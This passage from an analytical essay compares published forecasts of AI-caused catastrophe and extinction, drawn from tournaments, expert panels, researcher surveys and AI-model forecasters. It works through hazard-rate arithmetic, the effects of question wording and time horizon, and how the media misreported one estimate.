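The Astral Codex Ten post *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope behind the tournament's design, which was that experts would bring knowledge, superforecasters would bring skill at prediction, and together they would settle on good numbers. They mostly did not, and the peer-reviewed paper *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views.

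AI extinction was one of the few questions on which forecasts changed. In their first, private forecasts for 2100, the superforecasters' median was 0.5% and the AI experts' was 6%. By the end, these had fallen to 0.38% and 3%. The gap in percentage points roughly halved, though the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. The groups did not meet in the middle, since both medians fell.

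It isn't clear that persuasion caused even this much. Karger mentioned that events outside the tournament may have made experts less worried at the time. Also, 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. If the more worried experts were the ones who left, the experts' median would fall without anybody changing their mind. Karger agreed that this was a big problem for measuring changes of view. He was less concerned about the final figures, because the people who stayed barely changed their forecasts and he suspected that those who left wouldn't have changed theirs either. But their leaving could still have shifted the final median if their views differed from the rest at the start.

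Karger read many of the exchanges as they happened. Sometimes an expert based a forecast on Ord's book, a superforecaster replied that the book was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and the discussion went no further. In better exchanges, one person pointed out a fact the other had overlooked, and the other revised their forecast.

### Complaints from participants

Several participants have since described the discussions, and many were unimpressed. One wrote in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that only about a third of his group joined in and that the debate was barely better than ordinary internet argument. He also believed the organisers had counted him as a superforecaster when he wasn't one. Another recalled people who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and someone who estimated that fewer than 100 humans would live in the future.

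The low effort had practical causes. Participants faced 59 questions and wrote to each other in comment threads, where a reply could take more than a week. One participant said he had forgotten his own reasoning by the time feedback came. Most of his dozen teammates used anonymous usernames. Others wanted calls, smaller teams and far fewer questions, with more time for the main points of disagreement.

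Each camp also thought the other ill-informed. A superforecaster who worried about AI couldn't get sceptical colleagues to look closely at recent progress. They assumed it was the same hype that had led to disappointment before. A sceptical participant complained that most of the worried people understood machine learning only superficially and hadn't dealt with serious criticism of their views.

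Karger accepted much of this criticism. He had seen some excellent conversations, and some that reminded him of two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood. He would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure. But he pointed out that any study can be criticized for not having its participants think for longer, and he believed this one had engaged experts and superforecasters more than earlier work on the same risks. The institute's 2023 collaboration on AI is decent evidence for his view, since its participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on a single subject and hardly converged either.

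Some of the complaints also matter less for the medians than for the debate, because a few absurd answers have little effect on the median of 88 forecasts. It would be more serious if most of the group had barely thought about the question, since the median would then reflect their poorly considered answers.

### Anchoring

The complaint most relevant to the estimates is about anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a figure one has just seen. The background material for the AI questions listed seven earlier estimates of the risk. Four of them were 5%, and Ord's was 10%. The participant who answered 22% suspected that others treated the highest published figures as the view of extreme pessimists and didn't want to look more extreme. If so, the list lowered some estimates. It could equally have raised others, since someone with no prior opinion who sees 5% four times may well feel that 0.001%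 is an odd answer.

An experiment on members of the public shows how large such effects can be. The organisers recruited several hundred people online, whose median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between those of the superforecasters and the experts. The organisers then showed the same people a list of events of known probability, such as death by lightning (about one in 300,000), and asked for answers as odds. The median fell to one in 30 million, a 600,000-fold drop.

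This doesn't show that the lower number is right. When the organisers removed the rarest events from the list, several people picked the lowest number that remained, so the list may have replaced one anchor with another. A person who chooses the smallest option might mean "one in 30 million", or only "very unlikely".

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking for himself, thought the effect would be weaker in the tournament itself because most of the experts already had considered views about the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. His critic agreed that it would be weaker but asked by how much. Even if a change of format reduced the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of only 1,000, far less than it did for the public, their 0.38% for 2100 would become about one in 260,000. In 2024 Karger said that the institute had not yet tried the experiment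 on superforecasters or experts.

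## Panels, surveys and AI forecasters since 2024

The tournament's forecasts predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to current opinion. Since then, researchers have put similar questions to an expert panel, thousands of AI researchers, a small team of competitive forecasters and AI models. Most of these questions were about disasters short of extinction, but the answers still bear on extinction because the chance that AI kills everyone can't be higher than the chance that it kills at least a tenth of humanity.

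### The LEAP panel in mid-2026

LEAP is the closest thing to a successor to the tournament. In its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely an AI-related catastrophe was, using the 10% death threshold described earlier. The median expert gave 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to figures the institute quoted that September.

The institute also asked for forecasts conditional on two scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Assuming slow progress, the median expert put the probability of an AI catastrophe on this scale at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Assuming rapid progress, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. Even in the rapid scenario, then, the median expert gave a 90% chance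 of reaching 2100 without such a catastrophe.

The institute says rapid progress raises the risk roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold.

One can work out roughly how much weight the overall figures give to rapid progress. Suppose slow and rapid were the only possibilities, and let $r$ be the probability of rapid progress. For 2050:

$$2\% = r \times 5\% + (1-r) \times 1\%, \quad \text{so } r = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

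The 2030 figures give almost the same result, and the 2100 figures give a little over a third. The calculation is rough, because LEAP's scenarios also include moderate progress and medians don't have to fit the formula. But it suggests that most of the panel did not expect rapid progress when they gave their overall estimates. The 1%, 5% and 10% estimates are more relevant to a reader who does expect it.

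In their written explanations, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen before a tenth of humanity died, with some expecting smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first.

The institute's published highlights give only the experts' medians for catastrophe, so they don't show whether superforecasters are still far less worried than experts. The median superforecaster thought the much smaller "major harm event" slightly more likely by 2050 than the median expert did (70% against 62%). Members of the public gave it 35%.

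LEAP defines "expert" broadly. Of the 277 experts who answered its *Wave 2* (2025), 97 did research at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry. If the mix was similar in 2026, about 43% of the experts were computer scientists or industry professionals.

LEAP's figures for a catastrophe are almost the same as those of the 2022 tournament's AI experts for 2030, and less than half as high for the later dates. The change in who answered could easily account for the whole difference, so experts have not necessarily become less worried about the long run. The tournament's figures came from about 30 specialists, and many of its experts had links to effective altruism, whereas LEAP's panel is much larger and more mixed.

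### AI Impacts' survey of researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It carried out the latest survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

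On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023.

The median doubled, but the answers changed much less than that, and the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when only a few answers change. Across the three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. If two more people in every hundred had answered 5% instead, the combined median would have been below 10%.

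Twenty-six percent of respondents gave at least 25%. Answers also varied widely in 2023, when the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%, as Julian Kauk reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

Nine in ten of the people invited didn't answer, so those who did may have been unusually concerned about AI. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, addresses this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, using the 2023 data. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction.

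Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. People with so little interest in the subject are unlikely to have taken the survey because they were worried about it.

This is a good answer to the charge of selection bias, but the lowest option on that scale included people who couldn't remember ever thinking about the matter. If they give the same figure as everyone else, 5% may partly be what people say when something seems unlikely and they don't want to rule it out. Grace calls the answers rough estimates and thinks they are useful mainly because they disprove the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried.

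### A million deaths

Some of the highest recent estimates are for disasters much smaller than extinction. In late 2025, the experts in the Delphi study reported by Noetel estimated how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause "catastrophic" harm within five years. A million deaths would qualify, as would large financial losses or intangible harms. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design.

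These figures assume business as usual, with companies and governments adding no further safeguards against AI risks. When the experts assumed practical safeguards instead, only five risks stayed above 10%, though all 24 stayed above 5%.

The 18 risks aren't independent. An attack with an AI-designed virus could belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, as the study acknowledges, and a race between companies makes many other risks worse. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, the probability that at least one would do so would be $1 - 0.9^{18}$, or about 85%. The true probability could be much lower, but it can't be lower than the largest probability for any single risk.

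Even that is hard to reconcile with LEAP. Its median expert gave a 62% chance of a major harm event (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) by 2050 and, if one happens, a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. Together these imply about a 16% chance by 2031. The LEAP event needs far fewer deaths than the Delphi one, so it should be more likely, yet the Delphi experts gave more than 16% to dangerous capabilities alone. The Delphi figures are means, which high answers pull up, and they include intangible harms. The business-as-usual assumption would also raise them. Noetel warns that they summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the 10% threshold.

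Samotsvety (2024), a small group of forecasters known for doing well in forecasting competitions, also used a threshold of a million deaths. In October 2024 it published estimates of the chance that various dangers would directly kill more than that many people in any one year of the next ten. It estimated about 10% for AI, compared with 23% for war and 22% for a natural pandemic.

LEAP's 2% by 2050 is for a catastrophe that requires roughly 800 times as many deaths as the one behind this 10%, so the two figures don't show that the groups of forecasters disagree, though they may well. The disagreement within Samotsvety is much clearer. The six members who answered the AI question were all experienced forecasters answering at the same time, and they gave 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%.

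The answers vary so widely that the combined estimate depends a good deal on the method used to combine them. Samotsvety converted each probability into odds and took the geometric mean, which gives 9.7%. The median of the six answers is 13%, and the ordinary average is about 17%.

One member explained a high estimate by first giving superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within ten years. The forecaster then put the chance of AI causing a million deaths in a year, including deaths in wars fought with AI, at 70% if superintelligence arrived and 20% if it didn't.

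$$0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.40$$

Nearly a third of the total comes from scenarios without superintelligence, and much of it could come from wars that people start. This forecaster could give a 40% chance to a million deaths and still consider extinction very unlikely. Another admitted to moving back and forth between 0.2% and 20%, and that range may describe the uncertainty better than any of the single numbers.

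### AI models as forecasters

On 10 September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute collected the first published forecasts for AIRO, its dashboard of AI-generated risk estimates. The forecasts came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The institute chose the four models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, taking no more than one from each model family.

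Each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation. AIRO then reports the median, which for four forecasts is halfway between the middle two. The Forecasting Research Institute repeats the process every week.

The median probability that AI would be the proximate cause of a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

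The main reason to take these numbers seriously is ForecastBench, a test run by the same institute in which AI systems forecast events whose outcomes soon become known. Some questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. Others come from platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket, where crowds forecast or bet on events. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On the platform questions, a system built by the company Cassi AI scored better than the superforecasters' median.

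If models can match superforecasters, AIRO has the advantage that models don't get tired after 59 questions, as the tournament's participants evidently did, and can update their forecasts every week at little cost.

A "statistically indistinguishable" result doesn't establish equal skill. For Google DeepMind's system, the institute calculated that luck alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed about 14% of the time, which is too often to rule out equal skill.

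The human side of the comparison is also out of date. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for ForecastBench in 2024 and has used statistics to extend the comparison since then, an approach it admits becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in AI doing badly here. Its description of the 2024 round can still be correct.)

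A bigger problem is that forecasters can do quite well by copying. For questions from the platforms, ForecastBench shows them the current crowd forecast or market price, and Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's answers in an earlier round had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026) found that, after allowing for the number of tests, none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by 11 August reliably beat the price. The superforecasters' median didn't either. We therefore can't tell from the result whether the best AI systems have good judgement or are good at adopting other people's.

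Either ability would help with a question about next month's interest rates. An AI catastrophe by 2050 has no comparable price to copy, and the nearest substitutes a model will find on the web are published polls and forecasts, including LEAP's. The four models' figures for 2050 and 2100 are two to three times as high as LEAP's medians, so the models didn't simply repeat those, but they could have drawn on many other human opinions.

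Kauk's test of 241 models without web access gives some idea of how strong that influence might be. Their median answer to AI Impacts' general question was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among researchers. Almost a fifth of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the models probably echo what people have written and may give a false impression of consensus. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher figures, with a typical model answering about 13% at the top of the price range and 7% at the bottom. That may reflect better understanding of AI, but price is a crude measure of ability.

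The test also suggests that a small movement on the dashboard, such as a rise from 0.47% to 0.6% in a week, would probably mean little. When Kauk ran the same model again at the same setting, it often gave a different number. Nearly half the variation among single answers came from these reruns, and averaging five runs removed most of it. AIRO's models do research before they answer, so their answers may vary more or less than those in Kauk's test.

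ForecastBench also tests different systems from those used in AIRO. Cassi's entry runs several models through a long chain of searches and checks, whereas AIRO gives general-purpose models a simpler set of tools. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimated in November that general-purpose models were about six months behind specialised ones. He is otherwise enthusiastic, but he reports that when the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. AIRO includes a conditional question too. When each model assumed that AI capabilities would reach the upper part of its own expected range by March 2027, its estimate for a catastrophe by 2030 rose by about 40%. Nobody yet knows how good AI systems are at answering conditional questions of this sort. Alexander also notes that both human and AI forecasters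 have done poorly at predicting AI progress.

AIRO is probably best understood as a frequently updated digest of informed opinion. The institute calls automated forecasting a supplement to asking people. AIRO and LEAP both put the risk by 2030 below 1%, but AIRO's estimate adds only a little to LEAP's.

### The figures side by side

The table starts with the events that require the most deaths. All the percentages are medians unless it says otherwise.

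| Source | Who answered, and when | Event | Horizon | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP | Experts, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe, over 10% of humanity dead in five years | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP, slow progress assumed | Same | Same | Same | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP, rapid progress assumed | Same | Same | Same | 1% / 5% / 10% |
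| Forecasting Research Institute, AIRO | 4 AI models, September 2026 | AI catastrophe, at least 10% of humanity dead | 12 months / 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.01% / 0.47% / 6% / 12.3% |
| Samotsvety | 6 forecasters, October 2024 | Over 1 million deaths from AI in one year | 10 years | 9.7% (combined odds); range 1–40% |
| Noetel, Delphi study | 272 experts, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable intangible harm | Late 2030 | 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone (mean) |
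| AI Impacts, reported by Portfolio | AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | 10%; mean 18.3% |
| *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* | 241 AI models, November 2026 | Same as AI Impacts | None | 10% |

The last two rows are at the bottom because disempowerment need not kill anyone.

### From catastrophe to extinction

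None of these figures is for extinction alone, but the LEAP figures imply an upper bound on the probability each panellist would give to it. Let $c_i$ be the probability that panellist $i$ gives to an AI catastrophe by some date, and $e_i$ the probability the same panellist would give to extinction caused by AI by that date. An event that kills everyone also kills more than 10% of people, so $e_i \le c_i$ if the panellist's beliefs are consistent.

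The same then holds for the medians. At least half of LEAP's experts gave a catastrophe by 2030 a probability of 0.3% or less. Each of them must give extinction 0.3% or less too. That is already half the panel, so the median for extinction can't be higher:

$$e_i \le c_i \text{ for every } i \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \text{median}(e) \le \text{median}(c)$$

The LEAP experts' median estimate for extinction from AI should therefore be at most 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. By the same argument, AIRO's should be at most 0.47%, 6% and 12.3% by the same dates.

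Extinction by the end of 2030 would fit LEAP's definition at any speed, because less than five years remained after the survey, so all the deaths would fall within one five-year period. Extinction by 2100 is less clear, since humanity could in principle dwindle over decades. Read literally, the definition would cover that too, because the last people alive would all die within some final five-year period. But most forecasters were surely picturing something more sudden, and their catastrophe estimates may leave out slow extinction.

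The argument also requires people to attribute causes the same way in both cases. Someone might not count a pandemic that terrorists started with AI's help as an "AI catastrophe" but might count it as "extinction from AI" if it killed everyone. The argument requires consistent beliefs too, which some of the tournament's participants lacked. If the institute asked LEAP's experts directly about extinction, a few might give a probability higher than their own catastrophe estimate.

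LEAP's catastrophe forecasts put a ceiling on its experts' extinction estimates but don't show how far below it those estimates would fall. The 2022 tournament gives a rough idea, because its AI experts answered both questions. Their median for extinction was about a seventeenth of their median for catastrophe by 2030, and a quarter of it by 2100. If the same ratios held for LEAP's experts, they would put extinction at around 0.02% by 2030 and a little over 1% by 2100. These figures are guesses, because the ratios come from a different group of people, and I would not rely on them.

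The ceiling is informative about Hubinger's figure of more than 10% by September 2036. LEAP's median expert can give extinction at most 2% by 2050, which allows 14 more years. One possible explanation is that Hubinger expects AI to advance faster, but the ceiling is still only 5% when the experts assume rapid progress. So they must also disagree with him about how dangerous very capable AI would be. (The rapid scenario describes AI that matches or surpasses the best humans. The experts might have gone higher if the institute had asked them to assume the superintelligence Hubinger has in mind.)

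The ceiling applies only to the panel's median, so an expert who gave a catastrophe 30% could agree entirely with Hubinger. Samotsvety's answers illustrate how individual members might differ. If everyone died within ten years, more than a million people would die in at least one of those years, so each member's answer is a ceiling on their own estimate for extinction. The three who gave 1%, 2% and 10% can't consistently accept an extinction risk above 10% over roughly the same decade. The three who gave 16%, 35% and 40% could, although nothing suggests that they do.

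AI Impacts' 10% doesn't break the rule. Its respondents could put nearly all of that on disempowerment, or on dates after 2100.

### Wording and selection

Small changes in a question can shift forecasts about AI by decades. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which there is a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was instead when machines could take over every occupation, the year was 2098, 56 years later, though the two events sound nearly the same. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts doesn't fully understand why the answers differ. Estimates of extinction risk depend partly on when such machines arrive, so this uncertainty affects them too.

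Survey questions that don't ask for a probability are easier to answer, but the results are harder to use. In October 2026 Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers whether AI capable of improving itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found this very plausible and another 33% somewhat plausible. Together they are a majority of those surveyed, but a person who thinks the chance is one in 300, as LEAP's median expert does for a catastrophe by 2030, might well choose "somewhat plausible".

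Researchers can seem less worried about existential risk when a survey asks for their main concern rather than a probability. In a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers reported by Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. But someone could give extinction or disempowerment a 10% chance and still worry more about disinformation, which is already a problem.

Estimates can depend even more on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people at an event on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event, they answered a question adapted from AI Impacts' general one, and their median was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' median in 2023. Neither the slightly different wording nor the more than two years between the surveys is likely to explain most of the gap. People who attend an event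 about extinction from AI tend to be worried about it already.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. It's unclear whether this would raise or lower estimates of extinction risk, because these optimists might expect AI to do more good but also expect dangerously capable systems sooner.

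AI Impacts' sample probably underrepresents staff at frontier AI companies, because it found researchers through publications at venues where those companies have published less and less. Coxon's claim in the dispute of September 2026 was about what those staff believe, so a survey that reaches few of them can't confirm or refute it.

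## How the time horizon changes the claim

Evan Hubinger's estimate of "above 10%" covers ten years, while the LEAP experts' 0.3% for a catastrophe by 2030 covers about four and a half. Part of the gap exists only because a longer period leaves more time for things to go wrong. Calculating how large that part is requires an assumption about how the risk is spread over those years.

### Cumulative probability and hazard rate

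A forecast "by 2050" is a cumulative probability, the chance that the event happens at any time between now and then. The hazard rate is the chance that it happens in a given year, if it has not happened before. For example, a baby's chance of dying by age 90 is a cumulative probability, while an 89-year-old's chance of dying within a year is a hazard rate. People's hazard rates are very low for decades and climb steeply in old age, so a 20-year-old has a high chance of dying by 90 but a very low chance of dying in the next year.

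If $h(t)$ is the hazard rate $t$ years from now, the cumulative probability over $T$ years is

$$P(T) = 1 - \exp\left(-\int_0^T h(t)\,dt\right)$$

The integral adds up the yearly rates, and the exponential turns their total into the chance of surviving the whole period. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of extinction. When the total is small, adding the rates is accurate enough without the exponential. Ten years at 0.1% a year, for example, come to almost exactly 1%. With larger rates, addition overstates the risk because extinction can happen only once. At a rate of 0.1 a year for ten years, addition gives 100%, while the formula gives about 63%.

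The yearly rates determine the cumulative probability, but many different sets of yearly rates can produce the same cumulative probability. This causes most of the difficulty in converting a forecast for one date into a forecast for another.

### Yearly rates behind the published medians

Participants in the 2022 tournament gave figures for three dates, so we can calculate an average yearly risk for each period. Superforecasters gave AI a 0.0001% chance of causing extinction by the end of 2030, which was a little over eight years away, so the average was about 0.00001% a year. The same calculation works for the later periods and for the two sets of forecasts from 2026.

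| Event and group | To the end of 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction, superforecasters (2022) | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.007% |
| AI extinction, AI experts (2022) | 0.0025% | 0.054% | 0.04% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts (2022) | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| AI catastrophe, LEAP experts (2026) | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| AI catastrophe, AIRO's models (2026) | 0.11% | 0.29% | 0.14% |

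The superforecasters' rate for extinction rises more than a hundredfold after 2030, then almost fivefold again after 2050. Suppose it had been constant instead. Their 0.38% by 2100 would then work out at about 0.005% a year, and the chance by 2030 would be about 0.04%, some 400 times the figure they gave. Their reassurance about the near term therefore rests on a belief that the danger comes later. Someone who accepts their estimate for the century but sees no reason for the delay should give about one in 2,500 for 2030, not one in a million. (One in 2,500 is still low.)

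The AI experts' extinction estimates also depend on a delay in the risk, but much less. If the yearly risk were constant, their 2030 estimate would be about 0.3%, some 16 times what they stated. The yearly risk implied by their estimates peaks before 2050 and then falls a little. Perhaps they thought that by mid-century people would either have learned to control advanced AI or have failed to.

Unlike the other rates, LEAP's hardly vary over time. The tournament's AI experts thought the yearly risk of a catastrophe would be nearly six times as high in 2031–2050 as before, whereas the LEAP medians imply a rise of about a third. LEAP's low figure for 2030 therefore mostly reflects a view that the risk is low in any given year, rather than a belief that the danger is still far off. The comparison is rough because the panels had different members. The rates also may not match any individual's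 view, because the person with the median answer for 2030 may not have the median answer for 2050.

### From "within a decade" to "by 2030"

Hubinger gave one figure for one date, so nobody can calculate from it what he would say about 2030. One can only try out different assumptions. Take exactly 10% over the ten years from September 2026, and start with a constant rate. The end of 2030 was then about 4.3 years away:

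$$h = \frac{-\ln 0.9}{10} \approx 1.05\% \text{ a year}, \qquad P(4.3) = 1 - e^{-4.3\,h} \approx 4.4\%$$

If the rate doubles every year instead, most of the risk falls near the end of the decade:

$$\int_0^{4.3} h\,dt = \frac{2^{4.3}-1}{2^{10}-1} \times 0.105 \approx 0.002$$

That makes only about 0.2% by the end of 2030.

| Yearly rate | Chance in the first year | By the end of 2030 | By September 2036 |
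|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 5% | 9.5% | 10% |
| Stays the same | 1% | 4.4% | 10% |
| Rises by half every year | 0.09% | 0.9% | 10% |
| Doubles every year | 0.01% | 0.2% | 10% |

A rising rate fits Hubinger's view best, because a 5% chance of extinction within a year is hard to reconcile with the low risk he sees in present models. But the table uses smooth curves only for convenience. If the danger comes from superintelligence, the rate might stay close to zero until somebody builds a superintelligent system, then jump, and fall again if the system turns out to be safe. Hubinger's figure for 2030 would then depend almost entirely on whether he expects the jump before or after that date.

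"AI will not kill everyone by 2030" and "there is a 10% chance that it will within a decade" are therefore compatible. Hubinger would give Marcus's prediction a better than 95% chance of coming true under the constant-rate assumption, and 99.8% under the doubling assumption. They almost certainly disagree about how dangerous AI is, but you can't tell that from these two statements.

Within days, some writers had lost the distinction. In a light-hearted column, an Irish Times writer asked why anyone would pay into a pension with a more than 10% chance that all humans will be dead by the next football World Cup, in 2030. The writer credited the forecast to a "whistleblower" at Anthropic, which describes Coxon, who had given no percentage. The figure came from Hubinger, who hadn't resigned. The column ended by putting the odds that humans will still exist by 2030 at "almost 90 per cent". If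 the risk in Hubinger's forecast were constant over time, the odds would be about 96%.

The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combines separate claims in the same way, producing one that nobody had made. The summary directly underneath attributes each claim to the right person with the right date, so a careful reader could have spotted the mistake.

Shendruk (2026) makes a stranger slip in *Stop trusting the extinction math*. She quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" accurately, but a few lines later she restates his ten-year forecast as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030", only four years away. She then drops the date, calls the figure his p(doom), and lists it with undated figures from several well-known people. Her main complaint, that such numbers rest on no data, doesn't depend on the date, but the missing dates may explain some of the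 spread she objects to.

Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade" and Hubinger wrote "within the next decade". The two phrases are easy to confuse because they sound alike and because Hubinger's post, which Marcus reproduces, quotes Coxon's in full.

The change made the claim much more alarming. At a constant rate, a 10% chance by the end of 2030 means 2.4% a year, more than twice the rate behind Hubinger's figure, and about 22% over the full ten years. If he had in mind a risk that doubles every year, the new wording overstated his near-term estimate by a factor of about fifty. "By 2030" would be close to what he meant only if he thinks most of the danger comes in the next few years.

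### Timing and danger

When forecasters expect the rate to jump at a particular time, it is usually because they expect a particular kind of AI to arrive then. In that case, a dated forecast of extinction is roughly the chance that sufficiently capable AI exists by the date (the timing) multiplied by the chance of extinction by that date if it does (the danger), as in the earlier formula for superintelligence.

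The danger also depends on the date, because an AI system that arrives in December 2030 has very little time to kill everyone by the end of that year. It is more accurate to add up the possibilities by year of arrival, $s$:

$$P(\text{extinct by } T) = \sum_{s \le T} P(\text{arrival in } s)\,P(\text{extinct by } T \mid \text{arrival in } s)$$

In a hypothetical case, three forecasters agree that superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone, spread evenly over the five years after it arrives. The first is sure it will arrive at the start of 2028, the second at the start of 2030, and the third at the start of 2031. Their forecasts for extinction by the end of 2030 are 12%, 4% and 0%, only because they expect different arrival dates. Their forecasts for extinction by the start of 2036 are all 20%.

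The tournament's low estimate for 2030 may partly reflect doubt that AGI will exist by then. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports participants' estimates of the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Dividing the median extinction forecast for a given date by the AGI forecast for the same date gives a rough estimate of the risk of extinction if AGI exists by then.

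| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: chance of AGI | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| Superforecasters: implied danger | 0.01% | 0.15% | 0.5% |
| AI experts: chance of AGI | 9% | 46% | 87% |
| AI experts: implied danger | 0.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

The superforecasters' doubt that AGI will exist by 2030 explains much, but not all, of their low estimate of extinction risk by that date. Their estimated chance of AGI is 75 times as high for 2100 as for 2030, while their estimated chance of extinction is 3,800 times as high. The remaining factor of about 50 must come from a higher estimated risk of extinction once AGI exists. This is presumably in part because extinction would take time to follow AGI, and it may also be because people write down a tiny number when asked about a date only eight years away.

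These divisions are rough because only about 30 superforecasters and five AI experts answered the AGI question, many fewer than answered the extinction question.

The timing figures are also shaky. In the survey after the tournament, which defined AGI by its effect on human labour, superforecasters gave it a 13% chance by 2070. That is below the 22.5% ceiling implied by their extinction estimates, but it is also lower than the 20.5% chance they had given that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050. Their median forecasts for explosive economic growth in the same survey were more clearly inconsistent, at 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, although the longer period includes the shorter one. According to Hadshar, about 26% of the superforecasters thought AGI by 2070 at least as likely as not, yet about 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072.

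### AI timelines in late 2026

Some forecasters have since made their timelines, or estimates of when very capable AI will arrive, much shorter. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. By this they mean a system that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that had published AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress.

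Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution alone would raise the pace to 1.7 times the historical rate. In even the most aggressive version of their model, made less than three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November was under 4%.

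A forecast of extinction by 2030 can be obsolete within months if it uses predicted dates for AI milestones as an input. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for a lesser milestone, the automation of software engineering, from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. In the summer, the group said its timelines had become only slightly shorter. The group's views then changed much faster, and Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher went from about 2030 to 2027.

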